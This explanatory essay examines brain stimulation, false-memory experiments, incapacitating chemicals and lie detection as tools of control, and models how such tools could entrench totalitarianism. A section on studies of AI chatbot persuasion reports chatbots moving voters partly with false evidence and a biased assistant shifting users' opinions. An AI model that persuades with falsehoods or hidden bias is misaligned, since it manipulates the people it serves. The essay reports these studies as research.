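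Surgeons use deep brain stimulation to treat Parkinson's disease, usually by placing electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure that helps to control movement. *Psychiatric Outcomes of Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* (Pomes, D'Urso and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 16 studies of the treatment's mental effects. Some patients became euphoric or impulsive in the first year, usually temporarily, especially if the current reached the inner part of the nucleus, which has strong connections to brain regions involved in emotion. Apathy lasted longer. In one group, 3% of patients had it before surgery and 25% had it about six years later.

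Stimulation may not have caused all of that increase. Doctors usually reduce patients' dopamine drugs after the operation, which can cause apathy, and other groups in the review showed no such change. The findings on impulsiveness also conflict. *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus* suggests that stimulation may release a "brake" that normally gives people time to weigh conflicting options. But in one experiment that Pomes and colleagues reviewed, patients took fewer risks in a gambling task during stimulation.

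Changes in personality are harder to measure. According to *Deep Brain Stimulation*, a review of the treatment's psychological effects, some patients feel like the person they were before their illness, while others become impulsive or see themselves differently. Caregivers often notice these changes more clearly than the patients do. An implant can alter someone's mood and drive for years, but no one has used one to give a patient a specific opinion or loyalty.

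### Optogenetics and artificial memories

Optogenetics is far more precise, because it can activate one type of neuron and leave its neighbours alone. Marzullo writes that Delgado would have appreciated work like a 2017 experiment by Wenfei Han and colleagues. When the researchers used light to activate neurons in part of the amygdala, mice chased and bit crickets, and attacked sticks and bottle caps. They stopped when the light went off, and they did not attack other mice. Han's team also found separate pathways for the chase and the bite, which gave them far more control than Delgado had over which behaviour they triggered.

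Researchers have also used optogenetics to create false memories. In 2013 Steve Ramirez, Xu Liu and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) let mice explore a harmless box. A genetic switch made the hippocampal neurons that were active at the time sensitive to light. The next day, the researchers put the mice in a different box and gave them electric shocks while using light to reactivate those neurons. Back in the first box, the mice froze in fear, although they had never been shocked there.

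In 2019 Gisella Vetere and colleagues created a memory in mice without starting from a real experience. They activated the cells that respond to a particular smell together with pathways that signal reward or punishment. The mice later approached or avoided the real smell, which they had never encountered.

These memories link a place or smell to something good or bad. Neuroscientists do not know which cells hold a person's loyalty to a government, and the cells probably differ from one person to the next. The method would also be hard to use in people. Researchers breed modified mice or inject a virus that carries the necessary genes, then usually insert an optical fibre, since visible light penetrates only a few millimetres of brain tissue. A human brain is about 3,000 times as large as a mouse's. Doctors have used optogenetics to restore some sight to a blind man, but they treated the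 retina, which light reaches naturally. Covert use on a population is impossible with anything like present methods.

### Stimulation from outside the skull

Magnetic stimulation avoids surgery. A coil held against the head produces brief magnetic pulses, which create electric currents in the cortex below. In a 2022 trial at Stanford University, 29 people whose depression had not responded to treatment received either real or sham stimulation ten times a day for five days. The researchers used a scan of each patient's brain to decide where to place the coil. Four weeks later, depression scores had fallen by an average of 52.5% in the treated group and 11.1% in the sham group. This is a large effect, though from a very small trial.

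Weak electrical stimulation is cheaper and more portable, but less reliable. In a German trial published in 2023, 160 people taking antidepressants received either a weak current through electrodes on the scalp or a sham treatment. Depression scores improved by 8.2 points with the current and 8.0 with the sham, so the current made essentially no difference. A 2024 trial of 174 people who used a headset at home had a better result. On a different scale, their scores improved by 9.4 points with real stimulation and 7.1 with sham.

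The same technique may affect honesty. In 2017 Michel Maréchal and colleagues in Zurich asked 145 people to roll dice in private and report the results, which determined how much money they received. The researchers could not check individual reports, but they could estimate cheating from how often people claimed winning rolls. With sham stimulation, participants cheated on about 37% of the occasions when cheating would earn them money, compared with about 15% when the current increased activity in part of the right frontal cortex. Stimulation did not change the behaviour of those who cheated at every opportunity. The experiment involved small sums and a single session, so it is weak evidence that stimulation could make anyone honest in daily life.

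Focused ultrasound can reach small regions deep in the brain. In a 2024 trial on 20 people with chronic pain, 60% had meaningfully less pain the day after real stimulation, compared with 15% after a sham. A 2025 trial aimed ultrasound at the amygdala in 29 people with mood, anxiety or trauma disorders. Their symptoms improved over three weeks of daily sessions, but they all knew the treatment was real, so expectation may explain some of the benefit.

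All these devices require a person to sit still with equipment on or very near the head. Delgado, who later designed magnetic stimulators, dismissed claims of remote mind control as science fiction because electromagnetic pulses lose power and precision rapidly with distance. A state could use this equipment on prisoners by force, but not on the population of a city.

### Drugs and chemical agents

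Drugs are easier to give to many people at once, but they act on cells throughout the brain. During the Cold War, the United States produced about 60,000 kilograms of BZ, a compound that causes delirium, according to Asianet Newsable's *Scientists Sound Alarm on Mind-Manipulating Brain Weapons of the Future* (2025). The University of Bradford's *Global action needed to prevent weaponisation of toxin and bioregulator research* describes Soviet efforts to develop incapacitating weapons from natural toxins and similar chemicals, and remaining doubts about whether those efforts ended. The US Central Intelligence Agency also looked for drugs that would help it interrogate and control people. It gave LSD to some people without their knowledge, but never found a reliable method.

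Weapons of this kind make people confused or unconscious, which can break up a crowd or end a siege. But delirious people can't follow instructions, and they may resent the government more when they recover. A drug that increased trust would be more useful to a dictator. In 2005 researchers reported that a nasal spray of the hormone oxytocin made people entrust more money to strangers. When another group repeated the test in 2020 with 677 people, the spray had no overall effect on trust.

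The best-known use of a chemical agent of this type came in October 2002, after armed militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces released a fentanyl-based agent into the building and ended the siege, but 129 hostages died, or about one in seven, according to a US State Department statement carried by LatestLY.

Governments disagreed about whether the law allowed such operations. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention covers chemicals that cause temporary incapacitation as well as death, but lets states use toxic chemicals for law enforcement, including riot control. In December 2021 the treaty's members narrowed that exception by adopting the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons' *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), which declares that spraying such chemicals is inconsistent with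 law enforcement. It cites the organisation's scientific advisers, who concluded that these aerosols can have a very low safety margin, partly because they spread unevenly and people react to them differently.

The decision passed by 85 votes to 10. Russia's envoy objected that it did not specify which chemicals it covered, and told TASS that there were about 10,000 such substances, with uses in medicine and agriculture. The US State Department claimed that the vote had effectively ended the exemption. That overstates its effect, because the decision covers only aerosols (OPCW, 2021). It does not cover the "narcosis gun" that China developed, which fires drug-filled syringes.

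Michael Crowley and Malcolm Dando of the University of Bradford want governments to close the remaining gaps. In a book published in November 2025, they warn that research on the brain circuits behind fear, aggression and sleep could lead to much more selective weapons. Dando told reporters that such knowledge could be used to "disrupt cognition, induce compliance, or turn people into unwitting agents". The biologist Espona (2026) notes in a review of the book that the most alarming possibilities remain largely theoretical. There is no public evidence that any drug can make people obedient while leaving them able to work or fight.

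The lethality of the Moscow agent supports the case for stronger rules, even without obedience drugs. Crowley and Dando (2023), in *Lost in the Gap*, argue that toxins and the body's own signalling chemicals also fall into a regulatory gap between the chemical and biological weapons treaties. They recommend using several bodies of law at once, including human rights law and the drug control treaties, along with codes of ethics for scientists.

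### Images and sentences designed to drive the brain

A picture or sentence can reach millions of people without surgery, equipment or drugs. Researchers have begun to design such stimuli by first testing candidates on encoding models, which predict how the brain will respond to them.

In 2019 Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo used an artificial network to control neurons in V4, a middle stage of the monkey visual system (*Neural population control via deep image synthesis*). They matched between 5 and 40 neurons at a time to units in the network by comparing their responses to the same pictures. They then used the network to generate images designed to make a chosen neuron fire as much as possible. These images looked like abstract textures. According to MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test*, they made the neurons about 40% more active than natural images did. For most of the neurons tested,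 the researchers could also activate one while barely affecting its neighbours. The measured effect came within a fifth of a second of each image appearing.

Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues did something similar with text in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (2024). They scanned five people reading 1,000 six-word sentences and trained a model to predict the overall response of the brain's language regions. They then used the model to search about 1.8 million sentences for the 250 with the strongest predicted response and the 250 with the weakest. In three new readers, the first set raised activity by 86% compared with ordinary sentences, and the second lowered it by 98%. When four other people read the sentences in blocks of a single type, the differences shrank to 13% and 57%.

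The sentences show that this has little to do with persuasion. "Turin loves me not, nor will" was in the strong set, and "We were sitting on the couch" was in the weak one. The language regions respond most to text that is surprising or slightly ungrammatical, probably because it takes more work to understand, but a reader can do that work without believing the text.

In *NeuroVolve*, Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025) generated pictures to raise or lower activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, and showed them to six new people. The pictures designed to raise activity did so, but no more than the most effective ordinary photographs. Most of these generated pictures showed faces with strong expressions, which an advertiser could have suggested without brain data. The pictures designed to lower activity, mostly buildings and vehicles, had no statistically significant effect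 compared with neutral photographs.

Changing a belief would require several steps beyond increasing activity in the amygdala. The amygdala responds to many things, including threats and smiling faces, so greater activity doesn't show what a viewer feels, much less what they conclude. The response also fades soon after the picture disappears, while a lasting belief depends on changes in the connections between neurons. None of these experiments tested whether participants changed their minds.

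### Persuasion without neuroscience

AI chatbots already change people's minds without information about their brains. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) describes experiments in which a short conversation moved Donald Trump supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by up to 10 points. The chatbots mostly persuaded people by politely presenting evidence, some of it false, and were far less persuasive when researchers told them not to use facts. In a related study of about 77,000 people in Britain, the largest shift was 26.1 points, according to Corriere Toscano's *Elezioni decise dall'AI*.

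Chatbots can also affect what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations raised the proportion of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. Effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. Giving people more information changed their opinions but was no better at getting them to act. Even a reliable way of changing beliefs by acting on the brain might therefore not produce the desired action. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), one fifth of the books people could choose from were sponsored. People chose a sponsored book between 22% and 61% of the time, depending on how the system presented the options.

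Most of these effects fade. After a month, about half of the shift in political views remained in Britain, and a third in the United States. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that only 14% of the AI's effect on attitudes remained at a later follow-up. The AI had also persuaded more people to give to charity than professional canvassers did, but about four and a half months later it had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Moral judgements may change for longer. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a shift was still measurable after two weeks, although only about 50 people took part.

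As with the video replay data, a brain model would help a propagandist only if it were more useful than people's replies to the chatbot. Brain signals might reveal more about moods that people can't describe or reactions they want to hide. *MindPilot* (2026) describes a system that adapts images to one viewer by repeatedly adjusting them according to that person's EEG. But the viewer has to wear the sensors, and the system aims for a chosen brain response, not a change of opinion.

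### What limits use on large populations

The need for surgery is the clearest limit on how many people could be given brain implants. A team that implanted electrodes in two people every working day would treat about 500 a year, so 200 teams would need ten years to treat a million. A government could still implant electrodes in a few hundred prisoners or officials.

Differences between people limit the methods that avoid surgery. In *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023) showed the same pictures to six people and found that the correlation between any two people's responses, across several visual regions, ranged from 0 to 0.35. Pictures designed for one person worked better in some regions, but making them required scanning that person first. The Stanford depression trial also relied on individual scans. Much of these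 methods' precision therefore comes from measurements that nobody could secretly take of a whole population.

People also adapt, since the brain usually responds less to a stimulus after many exposures and the body develops tolerance to many drugs. Chen and colleagues showed each picture only twice, so their results can't predict the effect of the hundredth viewing. Audiences can also stop paying attention. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that one political firm sent more than 3 million messages during the 2026 US campaign and had about 35,000 conversations, a response rate of roughly 1.2%. In the US experiment, about one person in 25 changed their voting intention. At that rate, the conversations would have changed about 1,400 intentions, or perhaps 470 after a month if a third of the effect lasted.

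Physical methods of changing behaviour are easier to detect than persuasion. An implant shows up on a scan, a magnetic coil clicks loudly, and a blood test can find many drugs. A persuasive conversation looks like any other, and most US states do not require campaigns to tell voters that they are texting with an AI. Telling them might not help much. UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* describes an experiment in which 2,500 people wrote about social issues with a biased AI assistant. Their opinions moved towards the assistant's, even when the researchers had warned them about the bias. Outsiders could detect this kind of influence by comparing people who used a system with similar people who did not, but they would usually need records that only the company or campaign holds.

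## What mind reading and behaviour control could do to political power

Mind reading and behaviour control could make stable totalitarianism more likely. This is the worst case for humanity's long-term future, in which total political control lasts indefinitely because nothing inside or outside the state can end it. A dictator can stay in power without controlling what everyone thinks, as long as the people who could remove him never act together, and fairly crude tools might help him prevent that. The same technologies could also protect free societies and make treaties easier to trust, so much depends on who can use them first.

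### How totalitarian states have ended

The economist Bryan Caplan asked in *The totalitarian threat* (2008) whether totalitarian states are bound to fall or have just been unlucky so far. His preview of the chapter for the website Econlib (2005) described how the main ones ended. Nazi Germany lost a war after less than 13 years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and its Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao Zedong's death, Deng Xiaoping let people in China return to fairly normal lives and began moving towards a market economy.

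In the Soviet Union and China, change came from the top, when new leaders proved less committed to totalitarianism than the old ones. Caplan thinks contact with freer countries makes this hard to prevent. A totalitarian state that cuts itself off falls behind its rivals, but one that tries to keep up exposes its future leaders to evidence that life is better elsewhere. He concludes that the most dangerous technologies would be those that kept new leaders as committed as the old ones. He thinks the most dangerous political change would be a move towards world government, because it would have no rivals.

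If Caplan is right, cameras and informers do little to prolong a regime. They catch open dissidents, whom past regimes could already suppress, but not senior officials who have privately stopped believing. Caplan suggested that brain scans might one day let a regime keep such people out of the party, and that better psychiatric drugs might make people docile without making them less productive.

Scans would not solve the whole problem, because no test can detect a change of mind that has not happened yet. Mikhail Gorbachev, for example, may have been a sincere communist when he was rising through the party. The party would have had to keep testing him after he became leader, when he could have cancelled the tests.

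In a passage he quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. A note in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* gives his conditional estimates, which are 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall and 25% if it falls to one. Technology made less difference to his estimates. Cheap genetic screening for personality would lower the chance to 3% if parents stayed free to choose, or raise it to 10% if governments heavily regulated the screening. None of these estimates is specifically about brain scanning.

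80,000 Hours makes its own rough estimate of a 0.3% chance of permanent rule over the next century, by multiplying a 25% chance that technology makes it possible, a 25% chance that someone attempts it and a 5% chance that they succeed. It mentions lie detection as a way to find dissidents, but its argument is mostly about AI. A dictator could instruct an AI system to keep enforcing his policies after his death, which would solve the succession problem without brain scanning.

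### Devices that find dissent and remove it

Rafferty (2021) thinks Caplan underestimated the danger by considering only occasional scans. He imagines a whole population with brain-computer interfaces that can record and stimulate brain activity. Recording would expose people who hide their doubts. Stimulation could then train people out of disloyal thoughts by causing pain or fear whenever one occurred, or by attaching pleasant feelings to the leader.

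Behaviour control would also change how a state fights organised resistance. The state could capture one member of a group, alter that person's loyalties and use them to find the others. The group would then suspect any member who escaped from custody. Violent crackdowns often provoke more protest, but other people would not see a change inside someone's head, and so would not be angered by it.

Rafferty concludes that a totalitarian state would no longer need to rule the world to be safe. Its citizens could know about richer, freer countries without being tempted by them, and nuclear weapons would deter invasion. Ordinary dictators would then have a strong reason to become totalitarian.

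The part about recording is closer to reality than the part about stimulation, since no existing method of stimulation can give a person a chosen loyalty. Scale is another obstacle. In the original 2020 version of his argument, Rafferty counted a government as controlling its population if it controlled about a fifth of the people. In a country of 100 million, that is 20 million people. If one surgical team can implant 500 people a year, 4,000 teams would need ten years to implant them all. Rafferty's scenario is more plausible if people buy the devices for their own reasons and the government later takes control of the devices.

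Senior officials are a much easier target. Twenty teams could put implants in 10,000 of them in a year, and in Caplan's account, doubts among these officials bring a regime down. But they are also best placed to refuse the implants, or to remove a leader who proposed them.

One reader of the 2020 version also noted that the brain adapts, so people whom a device punishes for a forbidden thought might learn to think it in a form the device does not recognise. The software could adapt too, but it would not always keep up.

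### What the probability estimates are worth

In 2020 Rafferty also estimated the chance of such a catastrophe within 100 years by multiplying five probabilities.

| Step | Cautious estimate | Less cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Companies develop suitable devices and many people use them | 70% | 85% |
| Some governments use them to control their populations | 30% | 70% |
| Totalitarianism of this kind spreads across the world | 5% | 10% |
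| It reaches everyone | 90% | 95% |
| It lasts as long as humanity does | 90% | 95% |
| All five | 0.85% | 5.4% |

He compared the results with Caplan's 5% estimate, which comes to about 0.5% per century if the risk is spread evenly over a thousand years. He wrote that brain-computer interfaces would almost double the risk of global totalitarianism on the cautious figures and multiply it by nearly 11 on the other figures.

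That comparison is flawed. If Caplan's 0.5% came entirely from other causes, the two risks would add up to about 1.35%, or 2.7 times the original figure. But Caplan had already allowed for brain scanning, so the 0.5% probably includes part of Rafferty's 0.85%, and the true increase could be much smaller. The journal version leaves out the estimates.

Carl Shulman, who had also doubted that a decoder could read complex thoughts, thought one of the inputs was too high and another too low. He considered 70% too high for the technology because he expected AGI to come first. Rafferty had instead started from a 2011 survey that put the chance of AGI by 2100 at 50%, and assumed that brain-computer interfaces would be easier. AI has since advanced much faster than devices for reading or controlling minds, which supports Shulman's view.

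He also thought 5% was too low for global spread. A totalitarian state would not have to conquer nuclear-armed rivals if it could outgrow them, for example by leading in AI or in settling space. If the first probability falls to 20% and the third rises to 15%, the product is 0.73%, almost the same as before. But AI would then account for most of the risk that Rafferty attributes to brain implants.

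### A model of free and unfree states

Rafferty argues that if brain technology made dictatorship permanent, every free country would eventually become a dictatorship, over a period of centuries. Free countries would still sometimes become dictatorships, as they do now, but dictatorships would no longer become free.

A simple model makes the argument easier to test. Suppose that in each decade a free state falls with probability *a*, and an unfree state recovers with probability *b*. If F is the share of states that are free, the share a decade later is

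F′ = (1 − a)F + b(1 − F)

The share of free states settles at b / (a + b), where falls and recoveries balance. If *a* is 5% and *b* is 10%, two thirds of states are free in the long run (0.10 / 0.15). If *b* drops to zero, the long-run share is also zero, but the decline takes time. Each free state has a 95% chance of staying free each decade, so if every state starts free, as in the table, about 8% are still free after 50 decades (0.95^50 ≈ 0.08). The rates are illustrative.

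| Chance of falling, per decade | Chance of recovering, per decade | Free after 10 decades | Free after 50 decades | Free in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 73% | 67% | 67% |
| 5% | 1% | 62% | 20% | 17% |
| 5% | 0 | 60% | 8% | 0 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 95% | 78% | 0 |
| 0.5% | 1% | 95% | 82% | 67% |

Shulman replied to Rafferty that free societies could use the same tools to make themselves more stable. Soldiers and police might swear to uphold human rights and constitutional government, and take brain tests to show that they meant it, using equipment that outsiders could inspect. A general who wanted to seize power would struggle to find accomplices. If this cut each free state's risk of losing its freedom to 0.5% a decade, 78% of free states would still be free after 500 years, even if none ever regained its freedom after losing it.

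The long-run share depends only on the ratio between the two rates. Cutting both by a factor of ten leaves it at two thirds, although countries then change much more slowly. If the chance of falling into dictatorship is 5% and the chance of recovery is just 1%, a sixth of states are still free in the long run, so Rafferty's conclusion depends on dictatorship becoming permanent. His own list of possible defences gives some reason to doubt that it would. He suggests that hackers might shut the implants down, or that an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that destroys electronics, might free everyone within range. A pulse would also destroy hospital equipment and much else nearby, but a regime that relied on millions of networked devices would have new weaknesses.

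The protection Shulman describes could also fail badly, because a machine that tests loyalty to a constitution can test loyalty to a president if its questions are changed. If an elected leader took control of the agency that ran the tests, the country would be less likely to recover, because the new regime would already have a working system for screening its army.

The model treats states as independent and keeps the rates fixed for 500 years. But countries often copy or coerce their neighbours, and Shulman expects AGI and other technologies to change the situation long before the trend ends. After one century, 60% of states are still free in the one-way world, compared with 73% in the ordinary one. Rafferty accepts that most of the danger he describes lies beyond the first century. He argues for acting early because the problem would get harder to solve with each country that fell.

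### Proving that a promise is sincere

Two countries sometimes fight a war that both would have preferred to avoid, because neither can believe what the other says. Assadi explains this in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, drawing on the political scientist James Fearon. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100 to each, and a war would cost each of them 10. If both believe that country A would win with 60% probability, war is worth 50 to A and 30 to B. Both would be better off with any division that gave A between 50 and 70.

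Suppose A secretly has a weapon that raises its chance of winning to 80%, while B thinks the odds are even. A will accept no less than 70, and B will concede no more than 60, so they fight. A cannot prevent the war by saying it is strong, because a weak country would say the same, and showing B the weapon might help B defend against it.

Determination to fight is even harder to demonstrate than a weapon. Assadi suggests that reliable lie detectors could let leaders prove how determined they are, so each side would know what the other would accept. But the detectors would only establish what a leader believed, and leaders on both sides of a war have often sincerely expected to win.

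Shulman sees the greatest benefit in agreements about weapons of mass destruction and AI. National leaders could prove that they had no illegal weapons programme and no secret project to build AGI, or that they were not undermining a joint one. He called this potentially "an enormous factor". Inspectors have trouble finding small laboratories or software, so checking intentions would be most valuable where there is little physical evidence. It might also let rival countries slow AI development together, when each would otherwise continue for fear that the other was cheating.

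A leader who sincerely promises to keep an agreement may still break it later. In the territorial dispute, A might accept 60% of the land, grow stronger and then demand the rest. Its leader could have meant the promise and later changed their mind, or lost office to someone who never made it. Another reader of Rafferty's 2020 version proposed that leaders declare twice a day, under a lie detector, that they have never intended to break the treaty. This would catch a change of mind, but not a leader who had arranged to know nothing about a secret programme, so the tests would also have to include the generals and scientists who would run it.

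### Candidates, officials and everyday trust

Lie detection might also keep dishonest people out of power. One reader of *Don't Build Mindreading*, an essay against the technology, suggests requiring candidates for important positions to prove that they have good intentions and no hidden motives. Anti-corruption agencies could ask every official who awards contracts about bribes. Another reader points out that some wrongly convicted prisoners could prove their innocence.

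The economist David Friedman has considered what would happen if almost everyone had access to a cheap, accurate lie detector. Buyers could find out whether suppliers believed their own claims, and managers would learn what their staff really thought, so society would probably become richer. Government might grow because taxes would be easier to collect, or shrink because politicians would find it harder to lie to voters.

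Friedman also sees two unpleasant consequences. First, torture would become more useful, because an interrogator could tell when the victim had told the truth. The public might also object to it less, since officials could argue that an innocent suspect had only to say so. Second, because the machine detects belief, testing candidates would favour politicians who are good at believing whatever suits them, and sincere fanatics might take office in place of calculating liars.

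### Whether rulers would gain the most

Keller's essay *Don't Build Mindreading*, a response to Conduit's work on decoding thoughts, argues that the technology inherently favours people who rule without consent. A dictator's survival can depend on detecting disloyalty, whereas colleagues who enjoy working together gain little from it. Keller gives the example of Oskar Schindler, who saved more than 1,000 Jews from the Nazis by repeatedly lying to officials and bribing them. The Nazis would have stopped him if they had been able to detect lies.

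Keller thinks dictators fear most of all that people will discover how many others share their doubts. A test that found a few doubters early could prevent a revolt even if it missed most of the others. A model of riots that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978 shows why. Suppose 100 officers would each join a coup once enough others had joined. The first needs nobody else, the second needs one other, the third needs two, and so on, so all 100 eventually join. If the regime removes the officer who needs three others, the first three still act, but the next officer needs four, so the coup stops there.

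Keller imagines generals and business leaders putting on a headband each morning and taking a short quiz on the ruling ideology. Mild doubts would lead to re-education and serious ones to dismissal or worse. Decker, in *No We Should Not Develop Telepathy*, is more sceptical that Conduit will succeed, but thinks a working device would help totalitarianism more than any previous invention.

Readers of Keller's essay disagreed about who would take the tests. One replied to the proposal to screen candidates by saying that people in power would refuse, citing national secrets, or would insist on a device they had adjusted themselves. Existing institutions would also choose the questions, and might look for obedience instead of honesty. Ordinary soldiers and civil servants would be much less able to refuse. Another reader doubted that voters would care, since supporters of a politician who failed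 would find reasons to distrust the machine.

These objections are strong for countries where the ruler controls the courts and the press, but weaker where voters can punish a candidate for refusing a brain test. Politicians in many democracies publish their tax returns or declare their financial interests, partly because rivals do. But those customs break down when a popular leader ignores them, and brain tests would be more intrusive and easier to dispute than financial disclosures.

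Other readers thought Keller had exaggerated the harm to people living under dictators. One argued that modern regimes already prevent revolts by controlling communication, so mind reading would add little. If this is right, mind reading would lower the model's recovery rate from perhaps 1% to zero, instead of from 10% to zero. The argument applies better to popular uprisings than to doubts within the ruling party. Caplan considers those doubts more important, and censorship does not remove them.

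Another reader questioned whether a device that decodes words a person deliberately concentrates on could ever expose deception. Keller expects researchers to solve this problem because states would pay so much for a solution. One commenter would accept lie detectors but not general mind reading, arguing that lie detectors offer most of the benefits, while mind reading also makes people easier to manipulate. Another expects someone to invent the technology regardless, and wants it released openly so that people can prepare to resist it.

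Keller advises withholding money, hardware and personal recordings from such projects now, because a boycott after the product goes on sale would come too late. Knowledge spreads as employees change jobs and datasets circulate, so one company's good intentions offer little protection. Keller acknowledges that the same recordings might help people who have lost the ability to speak or move, and sees some benefit to AI safety, but doubts that these benefits outweigh the danger.

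### Why a bad test helps a dictator more than a treaty

How much a test's errors matter depends on who suffers from them. In the earlier screening example, only about 8% of the 1,080 people whom the test flagged were liars. A court could not convict people on such evidence, but a dictator who used the same test to look for disloyal officials could dismiss all 1,080. This would reduce the share of disloyal people among the remaining officials from 1% to about 0.1%, though it would also waste some talent.

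A mind-reading device could help a regime even if it didn't work. Psychologists have found since the 1970s that people admit more when they think a device can detect their lies. The regime could exploit this belief to extract confessions, or use a meaningless result as an excuse to remove someone it already distrusted.

Even a dictator can't ignore errors completely. If the errors are random and officials take the test every year, a loyal official has a 65% chance of failing at least once in ten years. Officials who know that loyalty will not save them have a reason to get rid of the ruler first. Purges also weaken a state, as Stalin's removal of experienced officers weakened the Soviet army before the German invasion of 1941. These risks limit how severely a regime can punish people based on an inaccurate test, but it could still use the results to decide whom to watch or promote.

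A treaty needs a much better test, because the people taking it may have a government's help in beating it. Suppose a country thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is cheating. If the rival's officials pass a test that is 90% accurate for liars and honest people alike, that chance falls to

0.1 × 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 1.2%

Now suppose that training lets liars pass 82% of the time, as it did in one recognition experiment. The chance after a pass becomes

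0.1 × 0.82 / (0.1 × 0.82 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 9.2%

The result is almost worthless, and a government that trusted it might stop looking for better evidence.

False alarms would be a problem for a treaty too. With a 10% error rate, a government that submitted 20 honest officials would have an 88% chance of seeing at least one fail. A leader tested twice a day would take 730 tests a year, and to keep the yearly chance of a false alarm below 10%, an honest person could fail only about one test in 7,000. A false accusation of building secret weapons could cause the crisis that the treaty was meant to prevent.

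Both sides would also have to trust the equipment. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest in which entrants wrote warhead-inspection software that seemed to work properly but contained a hidden trick. The winning program could be made to accept an object with very little nuclear material as a genuine warhead, which would let a country get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. A brain test would give engineers more places to hide such a trick, because its result depends on a statistical model that even its makers may not fully understand. Assadi thinks it is too early to say whether future technology will favour transparency or deception.

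Mind reading will probably become useful for repression before it becomes useful for treaties, because a dictator owns the machine, chooses the questions and can force people to take the test. This might change if researchers concentrated on tests that people cannot be trained to beat and that rivals can inspect, but regimes could use those tests for repression too.

### What existing laws leave open

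Most new rules on brain data are aimed at companies. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for explicit consent and protection of mental privacy, advises against non-medical use on children, and warns against monitoring employees' productivity. The recommendation is the first global standard on the subject, but it is not a treaty, and UNESCO cannot punish a government that ignores it.

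Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require that the law protect brain activity and the information from it. Two years later, its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain recordings that former senator Guido Girardi had made with one of its headsets. A constitutional rule can restrain the state as well as companies, which makes Chile's approach stronger than an ordinary privacy law. However, the amendment leaves it to later legislation to set the conditions for using neurotechnology on people, and it protects Chileans only as long as courts can enforce it against the government.

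In the United States, Colorado and California added neural data to their consumer privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut passed their own measures in 2025. California's law covers measurements of the brain and of nerves elsewhere in the body, and lets people limit how businesses use these measurements. Colorado's law covers neural data only when someone uses it, or intends to use it, to identify a person. It might not cover a company that records brain activity to infer moods or opinions without intending to identify anyone.

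The Colorado and California laws regulate businesses, so they do not stop a police force or intelligence agency from running its own tests. Investigators can also demand data that a company already holds, as they do with phone records. The 1988 federal law on lie detectors has a similar gap. It bars most private employers from requiring the tests but exempts federal, state and local governments.

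India's ban on compulsory tests comes closer to protecting people from the state, but it is based on the right against self-incrimination, so it mainly applies to criminal suspects. The 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects freedom of thought, and governments may not suspend that protection even in an emergency. However, the covenant does not mention brain recordings, and China has signed it but never ratified it.

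Governments have also tried to keep the technology away from rivals. In December 2021 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and 11 of its research institutes, partly because of what it called "purported brain-control weaponry". The department published no evidence that such weapons worked. Rafferty doubts that export controls could contain brain-computer interfaces for long. These devices need no material as hard to obtain as the enriched uranium used in nuclear weapons, and a foreign engineer could buy a consumer model and take it apart.

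He has more hope for a social stigma against non-medical implants, perhaps with an international ban like those on landmines and chemical weapons. He also suggests encouraging good headsets that only record, so that fewer people want implants, though he admits that their success might instead increase demand for something better. He warns that governments tend to abandon inconvenient protections in a crisis. A country that had banned compulsory brain tests might start using them after a terrorist attack, and could do so much faster if millions of its citizens already owned the equipment.

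## Adding up the effects, and why the total is uncertain

Some uses of neuroscience would raise existential risk and others would lower it. To estimate the net effect of more research, a funder needs two numbers for each route: how much sooner the extra research would bring the technology, and how much the risk changes if the technology comes sooner. The total is

Change in risk = Σᵢ Tᵢ × Rᵢ

Tᵢ is the number of years by which the research brings forward the technology on route i. Rᵢ is the change in existential risk, in percentage points, for each year sooner the technology arrives. A positive Rᵢ means that earlier arrival increases the risk.

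### An illustrative total

*Cause Area* (Cvitkovic, 2022), a proposal for making neurotechnology safer, puts world spending on neuroscience at about $20 billion a year. Suppose funders add $1 billion a year, or 5%, for ten years. If progress is proportional to spending, this adds half a year of progress in neuroscience. T is then 0.5 years for technologies that depend entirely on neuroscience, such as mind reading. If neuroscience accounts for 3% of progress in AI, as *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates, T for AGI is 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.015 years, or about five and a half days.

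McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, offers a value of R for superintelligent AI. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that researchers would need about 50 years to remove the danger. If the risk fell at a steady rate over that time, each year of waiting would lower it by one percentage point.

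Waiting also leaves people exposed for longer to other dangers that a well-behaved superintelligence could protect them from. Using Toby Ord's figures, McAleese put the risk from engineered pandemics and other future technologies at about 8% this century, or 0.08 percentage points a year if it accumulates evenly. Asteroids, nuclear war and climate change add about 0.003 points a year. On these numbers, the benefit of waiting is about 12 times the harm. The 50-year figure is the weakest. Someone who thinks safety researchers can achieve little until they have advanced AI to test would put R much closer to zero.

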